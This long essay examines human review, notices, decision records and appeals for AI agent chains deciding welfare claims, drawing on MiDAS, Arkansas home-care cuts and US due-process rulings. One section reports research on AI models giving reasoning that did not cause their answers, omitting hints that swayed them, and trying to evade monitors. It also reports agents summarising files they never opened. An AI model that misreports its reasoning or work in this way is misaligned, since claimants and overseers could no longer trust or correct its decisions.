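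Green's remedy also depends on institutions that have failed before. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt, and the Dutch parliament considered a hardship clause but passed its benefits law without one. Advance review would not have found the residential home with no safety contact either. An agency needs people who can deal with such cases afterwards, but Green is right that it shouldn't count them as a safeguard until it has measured what they catch.

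### Why a final signature suits agents poorly

Agents create a further difficulty because much of what matters happens before there is anything for a person to sign. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials at federal, state and municipal agencies about how their organisations supervise digital projects. Separate units for data protection, security and accessibility give approval at specific events, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and largely stop supervising afterwards. Some project teams cut back their plans before showing them to these units because they expected resistance.

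This arrangement can work for software that does the same thing every day, but an agent chooses its steps case by case and may draw on tools and records from several departments. Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents produce far too many events for a separate unit to approve each one. They would move much of the supervision into the departments that use the agents, but keep some central control because staff in those departments may come to depend on the technology. They interviewed six people, all from a course that one of the researchers coordinated. That is too few to describe German government as a whole, but the mismatch the interviewees describe doesn't seem specific to Germany.

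Their study is about approving projects, but approving single decisions has much the same problem. The official who signs the care worker's refusal approves only the last step of a long process. She can't correct the intake agent's omission of the texts unless she can see and reopen the earlier steps.

She therefore needs the care worker's own words, a list of what the agents asked for and didn't receive, and a way to send the claim back to a particular step. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing such screens with the non-technical staff who will use them, and separately from technical teams' tools. The department also needs someone to look across many claims, because a sudden fall in requests to employers could reveal a fault that wouldn't show in any single file.

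### How much review the promised saving leaves

A short formula shows how much time the official will have. If an adjudicator needs *T* minutes to decide a claim unaided and the agency has promised to save a share *s* of that time, each review can take at most:

(1 − *s*) × *T*

Suppose a claim takes 40 minutes and the vendor has promised to cut that by 90%. The official then has four minutes to review the care worker's chat and texts, the employer's form, the wage records and the staff rota. If the official spends the full 40 minutes on one claim, she uses the time allotted to ten claims. The same question of how much time is left for review applies to Nevada's generative AI tool for appeals.

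Reviewing 10,000 claims at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, or a fifth of a full-time job for a year. At twenty minutes each, it takes about 3,333 hours, or two full-time jobs. If an agency budgets for two-minute reviews but describes twenty-minute reviews to the public, the saving it has promised depends on shallow review.

The table compares several arrangements, assuming that the chain proposes to refuse 3,000 of the 10,000 claims.

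| Arrangement | Claims a person handles | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every decision from the summary | 10,000 | 2 | 333 |
| Approve every decision after reading the documents | 10,000 | 20 | 3,333 |
| Approve only refusals, after reading the documents | 3,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Decide those 3,000 claims before seeing the agent's answer | 3,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Decide a random 5% before seeing the agent's answer | 500 | 40 | 333 |

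Requiring a person to sign off on every decision leaves the least time for each one, and most of that time goes to claims where the chain is about to pay an eligible person. Requiring sign-off only for adverse decisions puts the time where a mistake harms the claimant most. "Adverse" has to include reduced payments, long delays and cases closed because nobody replied, or the chain could harm people without formally refusing them. Someone still needs to check a sample of approved claims, since a claimant paid by mistake may have to repay the money later.

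Having the official decide before seeing the AI's recommendation gives the strongest protection against automation bias because the official has nothing to copy. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar approach with 199 people. Designs that made participants think before relying on AI advice, including one in which they answered first, reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. Participants liked these designs least, so an agency should expect complaints from staff.

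The method saves little time when staff use it on every claim. Sending the official only proposed refusals is also a problem, because she then knows what the agent decided before she opens the file. Adding 1,000 randomly chosen proposed approvals would hide the agent's decision, but it would take about 667 more hours.

The care worker's agency could sensibly have staff review all adverse decisions with the documents open and decide a random 5% of all claims blind. This would take about 1,333 hours, less than half the time needed for a full review of every claim. Claims that an agent escalates would add to that total. The official should also decide first when the facts are in dispute, as they are in the care worker's claim.

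### Detecting a rubber stamp

An agency can find out from its own records whether reviewers are really reviewing. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, but it is ambiguous. If the chain is wrong in a share *e* of claims, reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors and wrongly change a share *w* of the correct decisions, the override rate is:

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose reviewers never change a correct decision and the override rate is 1%. The chain may be wrong 1% of the time with reviewers catching every error, or wrong 5% of the time with reviewers catching one error in five. In the second case, 400 of every 10,000 claimants get a wrong decision that an official has signed. Differences between reviewers are more informative than the overall rate. If files go to reviewers at random and one overrides 4% of them while another overrides none in 1,000, the two can't be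 reviewing files in the same way.

Reading time can show that a review was too short, though it can't show that a long one was careful. The software can record when a reviewer opened each document and when she signed. If the documents run to 2,000 words and she signs after 40 seconds, she hasn't read them. A reviewer who reads the files should take longer over long ones, so equal times for short and long files are a warning sign. Managers shouldn't set a minimum time, because staff would leave files open while doing something else. Managers should first check whether the daily target leaves enough time to read the files.

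The agency can measure *c* directly with planted errors, which are invented files with known faults mixed into the reviewers' ordinary work. The same method can test a checking agent. One file could be a version of the care worker's claim whose summary omits texts that are in the documents. Another could apply the safety-contact rule to a home that has no safety contact. The system has to stop these files before they produce a letter or payment. Staff should know that the agency uses planted files, but not which files they are.

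Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. If reviewers also override 1% of ordinary claims, and are right each time, a 30% catch rate implies that the chain is wrong in roughly 3.3% of claims and that about 233 wrong decisions in every 10,000 get past review. This estimate assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. The blind 5% sample can be used to check the estimate, because an official has decided those real claims without seeing the agent's answer.

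Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a benefits file is a different task, but the finding suggests that an official who almost never sees a mistake will get worse at noticing one. A more accurate chain could therefore make its reviewers less useful, so the agency should repeat the test after every improvement to the agents.

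## Telling people what was decided and why: Michigan's fraud system

An official who reviews the decision to refuse the care worker may miss that she texted her manager twice. The care worker would spot the mistake at once, but only if the agency told her that the refusal depended on whether she had complained. She would learn this from the notice, the message that tells a person what the agency decided, why, and how to challenge it.

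A usable notice starts with the decision, including the dates and amounts it covers. It gives the facts the agency accepted and the rule it applied to them, because the claimant may want to dispute either. It lists the evidence for those facts, so she can see what is missing. It explains how and by what date she can challenge the decision, and what happens to her money in the meantime. If she reads only "good cause not shown", she may spend her whole appeal describing how exhausting the nights were and never mention the texts.

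Agencies often get this wrong even without AI. According to Ho and colleagues, nearly half of refusals of food assistance in the United States in 2023 were either improperly decided or lacked adequate notice.

The US Constitution generally entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes their property, a principle the Supreme Court applied to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). An accusation of misconduct also has to be specific enough to answer. Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud without telling them what they had supposedly done.

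### How a mismatch became fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began handling claims in October 2013. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the fullest account of how it worked. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor coded.

The process started when MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's reports and an employer's wage records. Many discrepancies arose because MiDAS averaged a quarter's pay over its weeks. Robodebt also averaged income, but over a different period.

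MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer if she had chosen online correspondence and 14 if she used paper. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of establishing, but if she didn't reply in time, the logic tree produced a finding that she had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if she indicated elsewhere on the form that she had not given false information on purpose.

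The software usually made its findings at night. It then issued two documents with the same title and form number, one explaining why the agency thought it had overpaid the claimant and the other accusing her of fraud. It also issued a list of the overpayments, under which she had to repay the money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then arranged to intercept her tax refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

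The agency had received advice that would have prevented some of this. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to offer claimants fewer answers that led to a finding of innocence. But CSG also recommended telling claimants that the inquiry was about fraud, what the employer had reported and how much money was at stake, and having an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The agency's new questionnaire contained none of those details. It also dropped facts about the allegation that the old questionnaire had included, as well as the warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

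Claimants read instead that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that this wording fell far short of adequate notice. Adding a basic reason would have required only a change to a standard form. The court thought the document explaining the overpayment was clear enough but came too late. The fraud notice told people they had "intentionally misled and/or concealed information" but gave no facts to support this.

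### Messages that nobody read

Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits months or years earlier. One of them, Teddy Broe, had collected benefits in 2013. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency sent its messages to an online account he had stopped using because his benefits had ended. By the time he wrote to appeal in April 2015, it had charged him more than $8,000. It intercepted his tax refunds in May and rejected the appeal as late, but in November it decided in his favour, and it later returned his money.

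The notices didn't mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason, so someone in Broe's position might well have given up.

The agency charged Grant Bauserman $19,910 in December 2014, and he protested on time through its website. His case went to the hearings office, which sent it back. In June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund before settling his protest. When the agency finally considered what he had submitted, it found that he had been entitled to his benefits all along.

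Other cases are less clear. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. A year later it demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380, saying she had quit "due to other personal reasons". Someone had opened her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the demand, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving letters unread. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and she conceded that she had reported her wages wrongly but said it was a mistake. The agency could reasonably have asked both women for money, but it had no basis for inferring from their silence that they had meant to cheat.

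### What 20,000 and 40,000 count

Accounts of MiDAS differ on how many people it accused, mainly because they count different things. Magesh and colleagues report more than 20,000 false accusations, while Ho and colleagues report nearly 40,000 people accused and an error rate of 93%.

The 93% comes from a first review of findings that the computer had made alone. The agency checked 22,427 of these findings and found no fraud in 20,965, according to the Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported this as at least 20,000 people wrongly accused, although one person could have several cases.

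The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gives the figure of 40,000 people. This counts everyone in the roughly 50,000 cases then under review, whether or not the accusation was right. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the review was finished by August, with higher counts of both people and cases.

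| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 20,965 | Findings reversed in the first review, out of 22,427 |
| About 40,000 | People in the cases under review in May 2017, rightly or wrongly accused |
| 49,910 | People accused of fraud, in the final count |
| 62,784 | Fraud findings that nobody had appealed, all of which the agency reviewed |
| About 44,000 | Findings reversed among those 62,784, or 70% |

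The final review reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator took some part. The 93% figure describes only the first batch, so applying it to all 40,000 people overstates the error rate. The difference suggests that staff caught some mistakes, though they may also have received different sorts of cases. A 44% reversal rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and it may be partly because staff could use the same logic trees as the software.

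A reversed finding doesn't prove that the person owed nothing. The agency wrote in August that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. Its figures from May suggest another explanation, at least for cases in which staff took part. In 72% of the reversals by then, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't, so in many cases nobody found out whether there had been an overpayment.

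### Audits, court rulings and the settlement

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The next month, the US Department of Labor told the agency that every such finding needed a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make the decision. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

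The Michigan Auditor General published two audits in 2016, one of MiDAS in February and one of services to claimants in April. State officials later cited the April audit in court because it called most of the agency's form letters clear and comprehensive. The judge pointed out that the same audit had found a serious fault in the letters at issue, because the agency needed to give people the "facts and rationale" when it suspected false information. The February audit showed how the system had affected appeals, whose backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

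The federal lawsuit ended less well for claimants than the 2021 ruling suggested. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit protected two supervisors from liability because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did. By then only four claimants remained in the case, and each had received notices and a right to appeal months or years before losing any money. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional, so an agency can't treat the ruling as approval of such letters. But the ruling shows how hard it is to hold individual officials responsible for them.

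Claimants did better in the state courts. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of due process. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million, on top of $20.8 million in refunds it had announced in 2017. But only people whose money the agency had first taken on or after 9 March 2015 could share in the settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). A court gave final approval in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that many people had already spent their refunds on legal fees to fight the accusation. Michigan law now forbids a fraud finding based only on a discrepancy that a computer identified.

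### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Michigan officials could have explained a fraud finding, because the rule was simple and treated a failure to respond as fraud. Arkansas officials had trouble explaining their results even when they tried.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help older and disabled people at home with washing, dressing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgement with an algorithm that used a long assessment to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reports in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, and that the nurse who visited her could not tell her why.

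The state had a reasonable argument for the change, since two nurses might give the same person different hours, but consistency helps only if the calculation is right. Lawyers for people who had lost hours found that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly. The error affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their care. Nobody could have discovered it from a letter that gave only the new number of hours. A list of the answers used to calculate that number, showing how much each contributed, might have revealed the error within weeks.

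A federal judge found in 2016 that the department's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In a separate state case, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the department in 2017. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not properly informed the public before adopting it. The department moved to another method in 2019. The state case shows that public notice matters too, because it lets people object to a method before it produces thousands of individual decisions.

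### Reasons that did not cause the decision

A language model would have given Dobbs an explanation. It can write a fluent reason for any decision, whether or not that reason affected the result.

Anthropic researchers found a simple example when they traced the internal workings of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the model had not used that method.

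In the care worker's chain, the problem arises regardless of the model's inner workings, because the agent that writes the decision letter receives only an approved decision and a few lines of reasons. If it writes that the agency "carefully considered all the evidence", it is using a phrase common in such letters. In tests in 2026, Kozachek and Srivastava found agents summarising files they had never opened, so a letter could also cite a document that no agent had read.

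Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The employer's phrase "personal reasons" could similarly tip the eligibility agent towards refusal without appearing in the agent's stated reasons.

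In the same study, explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so longer reasoning was not a sign of honesty.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports more reassuring results from tests without planted hints. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and checked whether they gave the same answer to both and justified each. GPT-4o mini did so in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04%. However, a model that seldom contradicts itself may still leave out what influenced its answers.

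The type of task matters too. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models struggle to hide their reasoning when they can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. If this carries over to benefits work, an agent's account of a long wage calculation deserves more trust than its account of why a resignation looked personal, which it could have decided without writing out any steps. All of these models are old by now, so an agency should test its own.

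People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions. No Florida case manager would have written that she sanctioned a mother because of her name. With an agent, though, an agency can run the same file again with one thing changed. Suppose the eligibility agent refuses the care worker in 90 of 100 runs and explains that she hasn't shown she complained. The agency then adds the texts to the file. If refusals fall to 5, the stated reason is probably real. If the agent still refuses her in 80 runs, something else is behind the decision, and the agency can try deleting "personal reasons" next. The test shows what usually drives the agent's decisions, though it can't prove what drove the decision in a particular run.

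The designer can also make invented reasons less likely. The eligibility agent could first record separate findings on whether the conditions were unsafe, whether she reported them, and whether the employer had a chance to act. A fixed rule would then combine the findings into a decision. It would still be uncertain how the agent reached each finding, but a letter based on the findings would at least describe the step that produced the decision. The agent also needs a way to report that the findings don't fit her case, or the fixed rule will bring back the rigidity that hurt Dutch parents.

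### Legal rights to an explanation in Europe

European law entitles some people to more than a plausible explanation. The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU delivered on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached the result.

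The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see.

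The words "actually applied" are a problem for an agency that uses language models, because a reason that a model writes afterwards may not describe what it applied, and the agency may be unable to tell. Rerunning the file with different facts comes closer to what the court suggested. The judgment remains good law in December 2026, but it concerns automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording is part of the current EU negotiations.

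Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies to decisions that an official makes based on an AI system's output. It covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess eligibility for essential benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the agency to explain it. The agency must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because she has to ask, Article 86 doesn't replace a proper notice.

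It is unclear when Article 86 will apply to benefits software. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is not in the part of the Act that contains the duties for high-risk systems, which the EU postponed to 2 December 2027. But it relies on that part to define which systems are high-risk, so people may be unable to use it for benefits software until the later date. An agency would be unwise to plan on either date without legal advice.

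### The decision record

An agency can explain a decision honestly only if it has kept a decision record, which is a stored account of the evidence, rules, software versions and steps that produced the decision. The software should write this record while the claim is moving through the chain, because an AI agent asked to reconstruct it later could invent a tidy account.

| What to store | In the care worker's record |
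| --- | --- |
| Source documents | Her full chat, resignation message and wage records, and the employer's form, all unedited |
| Each fact and its origin | "Told manager three times": claimant, in chat, unconfirmed |
| The rule and its version | The good-cause provision and the edition of the manual in force when she resigned |
| Each agent's input and output | The intake summary as the evidence agent received it, and which files each agent opened |
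| The model and its settings | The exact version, the agent's instructions and the date they last changed |
| Human actions | Who opened which documents, for how long, and what they changed |
| Rejected alternatives | A draft that would have paid her, and why the checking agent returned it |
| The notice and its delivery | The text she received, how the agency sent it, and whether it came back |

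If the agency asks the model which alternatives it rejected, the model may make up a list. The agency should instead store alternatives that really existed, such as earlier drafts or different results from repeated runs. It should also record the model's written reasoning as one of the model's outputs, but nobody should treat that reasoning as proof of why the model decided as it did.

Even a crude log can help show who made a decision. MiDAS marked each step the software took by itself with the word "batch". An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, but the judge noticed that the key steps were marked "batch" and had taken place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

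A full record also creates a privacy risk, because it gathers health details and private messages in one place. The agency has to restrict who can open it and decide when to delete it. It must keep the record for at least as long as anyone can challenge the decision or the agency can demand money back. Vendors also retire old models, so the agency may be unable to run the file again by the time of a late appeal. For disputed claims, it should do the comparison runs while the model is still available and store the results.

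### Two notices for the care worker

Suppose an official refuses her claim because she has not shown that she complained before resigning. The following notice is invented, but it resembles Michigan's in giving conclusions without facts:

> Your claim for benefits has been denied. You left your job for personal reasons. Good cause was not established. After careful review of all available information, you do not meet the requirements of Section 29. You may have appeal rights. Please log in to your account for more information.

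She would learn from the notice that the agency disbelieves her, but not which point it doubts. The notice presents her employer's phrase, "personal reasons", as fact. Nothing in it suggests that two text messages could change the result.

A better notice, with invented dates and rules, might read:

> We have refused your claim for unemployment benefit from 9 March 2026.
>
> You resigned on 2 March. Someone who resigns over unsafe conditions can still get benefit if she first told her employer about the problem and gave it a chance to put things right (Section 29, paragraph 3). We accept that two staff covered the whole home at night and that this was unsafe. We do not have enough evidence that you told your manager before you left.
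>
> You told us in our online chat on 10 March that you spoke to your manager once and texted her twice. Your employer says it has no record of this. We asked you for the texts on 12 March and have not received them. Your resignation message does not mention staffing.
>
> Copies of the texts that show their dates could change this decision. If you no longer have them, call us. A statement from a colleague may also help.
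>
> Software collected the documents and suggested a decision. Maria Lopez, a benefits officer, read the documents and made the decision. You can ask us for a copy of your file.
>
> You can appeal by 30 April 2026 by phone, by post or online. It is free, and you do not need a lawyer. If you miss the date for a good reason, such as illness or not getting this letter, you can still ask us to accept your appeal. Keep filing your weekly claims while you wait, so that we can pay you for those weeks if you win.

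The second notice is several times as long because it adds facts the recipient can check. These facts should come from the decision record, and the software can block any letter containing a fact that isn't in the record. The sentence about Maria Lopez has to be true, so the agency shouldn't claim that she read the file if she spent 40 seconds on it.

The agency should test the notice by asking people who have claimed benefits what they would send in reply. If most of them wouldn't think of sending the texts, the wording has failed, however complete it is. The agency should send the notice by post and text message as well as to the online account, because a person who has stopped claiming has no reason to log in.

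## Handling appeals

Suppose the care worker gets the better notice, finds her two texts on an old phone and appeals. In an ordinary office, a second official would read the file and decide again. When a chain of agents has handled the case, the file itself may be faulty, because the refusal rests on summaries that dropped her evidence and on a phrase that came from her employer. To help her, an appeal has to reopen the facts, review both the rule and how it was applied, correct the source data, rerun the later steps and prevent the old error from returning.

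### The care worker's appeal, step by step

The reviewing official starts by accepting the texts, even though the applicant missed the agency's first request for them, and reading her original chat as well as the intake summary. A reviewer limited to the existing file would find the same gap in the evidence and probably uphold the refusal.

The texts prove that she complained to her manager. But the agency's manual requires a complaint to the employer's "designated safety contact", and the home doesn't have one. If the reviewer can only check whether the eligibility agent applied the manual correctly, she will lose again, even with better evidence. He needs the authority to decide that the manual requires more than the law does.

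The evidence agent's file still lists "personal reasons (stress)" as her reason for leaving, and other parts of the system may hold copies. He then marks the entry as wrong in each place, with the date and his reason. He shouldn't delete it, because the decision record has to show what the first decision relied on.

The steps that used the wrong entry now have to run again. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) distinguishes retrying a task from recovery, which means stopping, undoing or compensating for what an agent did in the outside world. Running the chain again on the old summary would only be a retry, and would probably produce the same refusal. Recovery here means running the eligibility, checking and letter steps on the corrected file, paying her for the weeks since 9 March, and notifying any other office that acted on the refusal.

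A re-run can also change findings that nobody disputed. If the vendor has updated the model since March, the eligibility agent might now reject wage records that it accepted before, and she would face a new ground for refusal just because she appealed. The agency should keep the undisputed findings fixed and have an official approve any change not requested in the appeal.

Finally, the error has to stay corrected. If the system imports the employer's form again overnight, "personal reasons" could overwrite the reviewer's entry. The agency also has to change the manual. Australia's welfare department obeyed the tribunal in individual Robodebt cases but kept averaging income for everyone else. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. Anyone could then see whether the agency had dropped the safety-contact rule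 after she won.

### Hearings before benefits stop

The care worker appeals against a refusal to start paying her. People who already receive benefits worry instead that the money might stop before anyone hears their case.

By 1968, New York City had what looked like a fairly careful procedure for ending welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss it with the recipient first. If a supervisor agreed that the payments should end, the recipient received a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped immediately. Only then could she get a full hearing, and she would receive the missed payments if she won. The state was supposed to hold the hearing within ten working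 days and decide within another twelve, but in practice it missed these deadlines.

Several recipients sued. Juan DeJesus had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, but he disputed the facts, saying he didn't use drugs. Altagracia Guzman risked losing hers because she wouldn't help the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy didn't apply to her circumstances.

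In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution required a hearing before an agency stopped someone's welfare payments. A recipient who wrongly loses her benefit may lose "the very means by which to live" while she waits for a decision on her appeal. Having to find money for food and rent also leaves her less able to fight the agency.

The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to the decision maker, question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she had one. The decision maker could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to give reasons and rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing.

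The majority thought written statements were a poor substitute, partly because many recipients couldn't write effectively and partly because a letter can't adapt to whatever the official seems to find important. It also thought the caseworker couldn't speak for the recipient, since he had usually gathered the evidence against her. The same objection applies to an evidence agent that builds the file and then summarises the claimant's side of it for the reviewer.

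Justice Hugo Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it had good reason to think ineligible, and that many of them could never pay the money back. The majority accepted that agencies probably wouldn't recover much of it, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost.

### The three-factor test

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this protection to disability benefits. Eldridge had been receiving them for chronic anxiety and back strain. The agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled and ended his payments without a hearing. He could get one afterwards, but the whole process took more than a year.

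The Court set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

- what the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The factors resemble a cost-benefit test, although the Court gave no formula and stressed that money alone doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a hearing reduces the rate of wrongful terminations from *e*₁ to *e*₂, each wrongful termination does harm worth *H*, and the hearing costs *C* per case. On a purely financial view, the hearing is worth holding if:

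(*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *H* > *C*

If hearings cut the rate of wrongful terminations from 10% to 4%, and each wrongful termination costs a family $3,000, the average benefit is $180 per case. A hearing would then pass a cost-benefit test only if it cost less than $180.

Eldridge lost on each factor. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so the Court expected a disabled worker to be less desperate than a welfare recipient. The agency usually based its decision on doctors' reports, which suit a written procedure. It also told people its tentative conclusion and let them see the evidence and respond before it stopped paying. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the Court's assumption about need speculative. He noted that after Eldridge's benefits ended, a lender foreclosed on the family's home, their furniture was repossessed, and the whole family had to sleep in one bed.

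A chain of agents affects two of the factors. If the agents are poor at judging disputed resignations, a hearing prevents more errors. If they can assemble the papers cheaply, a hearing costs less. Both changes favour more hearings. But the Court also wrote that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency could argue for fewer hearings because its chain is accurate on average, even if the chain gets nearly every case like the care worker's wrong.

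Both rulings concerned payments that had already begun. They don't establish that the agency must pay a new applicant like her while she appeals.

### Who pays while people wait

Suppose software ends benefits for 1,000 people who each receive $400 a week, and all of them appeal. The appeals take ten weeks, and 600 people win.

| | Payments stop during the appeal | Payments continue during the appeal |
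| --- | --- | --- |
| The 600 who win | Go without $2.4 million in total, then receive back pay | Keep their income |
| The 400 who lose | Receive nothing | Receive $1.6 million that the agency may try to recover |

If payments stop during an appeal, entitled people wait for $2.4 million they are owed, and some miss rent, while a slow appeal costs the agency little. If payments continue, the agency risks up to $1.6 million and can halve that sum by deciding appeals in five weeks, so it has a financial reason to hear appeals quickly and find faults early. This matters more with software than with a single caseworker, because a bad update could end thousands of people's benefits overnight.

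The Court in *Mathews* expected that most people would appeal if payments continued in the meantime, which would lengthen the queue for everyone. Someone who loses her appeal could also owe $4,000 she has already spent. The agency should tell her about that risk before she chooses, and the law could let the agency waive the debt if she appealed in good faith.

### Designs for contestable systems

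A hearing achieves little if the official can't find or change what the software did. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what makes a system contestable. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada started from the right to human intervention in European data protection law. He argued for "contestability by design", in which designers prepare for challenges to a system's decisions when they build it.

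In *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues drew on earlier research to build a framework for contestability that covers a system's whole life. It combines features such as explanations and requests for human review with practices such as quality checks after launch and oversight by outsiders. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller studied responses to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework to learn what people understand by contestability. Respondents disagreed about what it involves, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and described something similar to challenging a human decision.

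The care worker can make an ordinary appeal only after the agency has refused her, but under Alfrink and colleagues' framework, a union or care workers' group might have objected to the safety-contact rule before she resigned.

There is little evidence from users. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Lyons and colleagues, people choosing between hypothetical review processes preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a video of an imaginary contestable camera car. Neither study followed people appealing against a real benefit decision, so it remains uncertain whether these designs get more errors corrected.

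Work on agents has mostly left appeals out. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, to see which controls a reader could identify. The tools the agents used were clear in 40 documents, and records of the agents' actions were clear in 37. Two documents clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action. Only one clearly showed a way for people to challenge a wrong action, and it was Alfrink and colleagues' general framework, which doesn't describe an agent system. One researcher did most of the classifying, and developers may have controls that they don't publish. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that an agent product comes with a usable appeals function.

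Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should be enough to overturn a decision. They distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, which accepts the decision and tells the person how to get a better one next time. For example, a rejected loan applicant contests the decision by showing that the bank recorded the wrong salary, while advice to save more before reapplying is recourse.

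They describe an automated decision as a comparison between an estimate and a threshold. The software approves the person if:

*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

Here *x̃* is the information on file, *p̂* is the model's estimate of the probability that she qualifies, and *τ* is the threshold. The information may be wrong, as with "stress" in the care worker's file. The software may have ignored evidence that would outweigh everything else, such as her texts. Or several equally well-supported models may give different results for her, and then the agency has little reason to prefer the one that led to her refusal.

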